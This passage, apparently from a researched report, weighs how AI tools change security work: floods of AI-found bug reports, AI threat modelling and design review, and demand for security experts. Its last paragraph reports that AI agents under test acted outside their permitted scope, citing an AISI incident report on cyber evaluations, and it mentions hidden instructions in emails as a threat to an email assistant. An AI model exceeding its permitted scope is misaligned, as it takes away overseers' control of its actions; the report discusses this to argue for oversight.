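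An AI developer would have an easier time than OpenSSL because it can choose when to run the search and knows how its own product works. It also wouldn't receive reports of the same flaw from a dozen strangers. Such duplicate reports made the Linux kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Linux creator Linus Torvalds.

Those duplicates are a reason to use automated attackers. Torvalds says that if one person has found a bug with AI tools, somebody else probably has too, and some of those people will be criminals. A company that runs the same tools on the email assistant first can fix many of the flaws that criminals would find.

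The flood of reports has also made bug bounties a weaker alternative to an in-house expert. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that Google stopped accepting new submissions to its open-source programme on October 1, 2026, after an increase in invalid reports. Shubham Shah, an experienced researcher, told Help Net Security that he couldn't see himself continuing to report high-quality work to some programmes, because they can't tell him apart from people with no credibility. A company that relies on bounties may lose skilled researchers while still receiving poor reports.

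### Threat models, designs and persuasion

In all of these tests, the AI worked on finished software or a running network. An adversarial practitioner also decides which attackers matter, questions designs before anyone has written code, and persuades the team to change them. There is much less evidence on how well AI does these three things, and it is mostly indirect.

A language model can write a threat model for the email assistant in a minute. It will probably include hidden instructions in emails, because so many people have written about them. Deciding what to leave out is harder. If the model lists 200 threats and ten matter, it may have missed nothing, but the team has the same sorting problem as OpenSSL. Choosing the ten requires knowing who uses the product, what losses the company could tolerate and who has a grudge against it. Some of that knowledge can go into the model's instructions,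 but only if somebody thinks to write it down.

The same problem affects designs. In the field study, if the plan from the team that shelved an unsafe feature had stated as fact that only support staff would use the feature, an AI reviewer might have accepted that. A person on the team could have heard the assumption in a meeting and challenged it before anyone wrote the plan. But a company can have a model review every design automatically, including those of developers who would never think to ask for help.

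A good experiment would start with the written designs of, say, 30 products before development begins. An adversarial practitioner, a developer with an AI model, and the model alone would each propose their five highest-priority changes to each design. Outside testers would later attack the finished products, and the researchers would count how many serious flaws each set of changes would have prevented. The limit of five is needed because the longest list would otherwise win.

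AI may help with persuasion more than one would expect. AI tools can now build the working attacks that the security-trained engineer in the field study long had no time to build, and can often write a patch too. With such a tool, a part-time security champion might have achieved much of what that engineer did.

But a demonstration doesn't give anybody a reason to stop work on a feature. An automated attacker would mostly produce more tickets, like the ones the dashboard team ignored until its workshop. A company could address this with a rule that no product launches while a serious, demonstrated flaw remains unfixed. It would then have less need of a persuasive colleague, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as serious.

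### Effects on the demand for experts

Using AI to search for flaws should reduce the time people spend looking for them, but it can still increase the total amount of work. Suppose a team used to deal with nine suspected flaws a month, and each took ten hours to find and five to assess and fix, or 135 hours in all. If AI finds 70 a month with no human work, assessing and fixing them still takes 350 hours. The hours are hypothetical, but OpenSSL's monthly count did rise from nine to 70. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* that the maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey.

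This increase may not last. Many of the flaws had been in the code for years, and Stenberg expects the wave to slow eventually. AI may also get better at judging which findings matter. If it does, a company could need fewer people than before 2026, so a developer shouldn't plan its permanent staff around this year's backlog.

Attackers will have the same AI tools, which increases demand for security experts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security. In June, Anthropic's security team reported turning recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI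 agents can build such attacks from public clues about a flaw, which leaves less time to prepare a fix in private.

Haigh doesn't claim that AI can now break into any well-defended organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he told organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, watch for intruders and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and acknowledged that none of this was new. Most of this work falls to engineers and operations staff. Better-equipped attackers may therefore increase demand for people who can patch quickly more than demand for people who can think like an attacker.

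An automated attacker can take over the routine search for coding errors, so each adversarial practitioner could cover more products. This weakens the case for putting one on every team, but strengthens the case for using the practitioner's time on designs, on the few findings that nobody else can judge, and on the automated attacker itself. The automated attacker needs this attention because AI agents under test have acted outside their permitted scope, including in AISI's *Incident Report* on its own cyber evaluations. A company that gives every team an automated attacker therefore needs someone to work out what it could do outside that scope.
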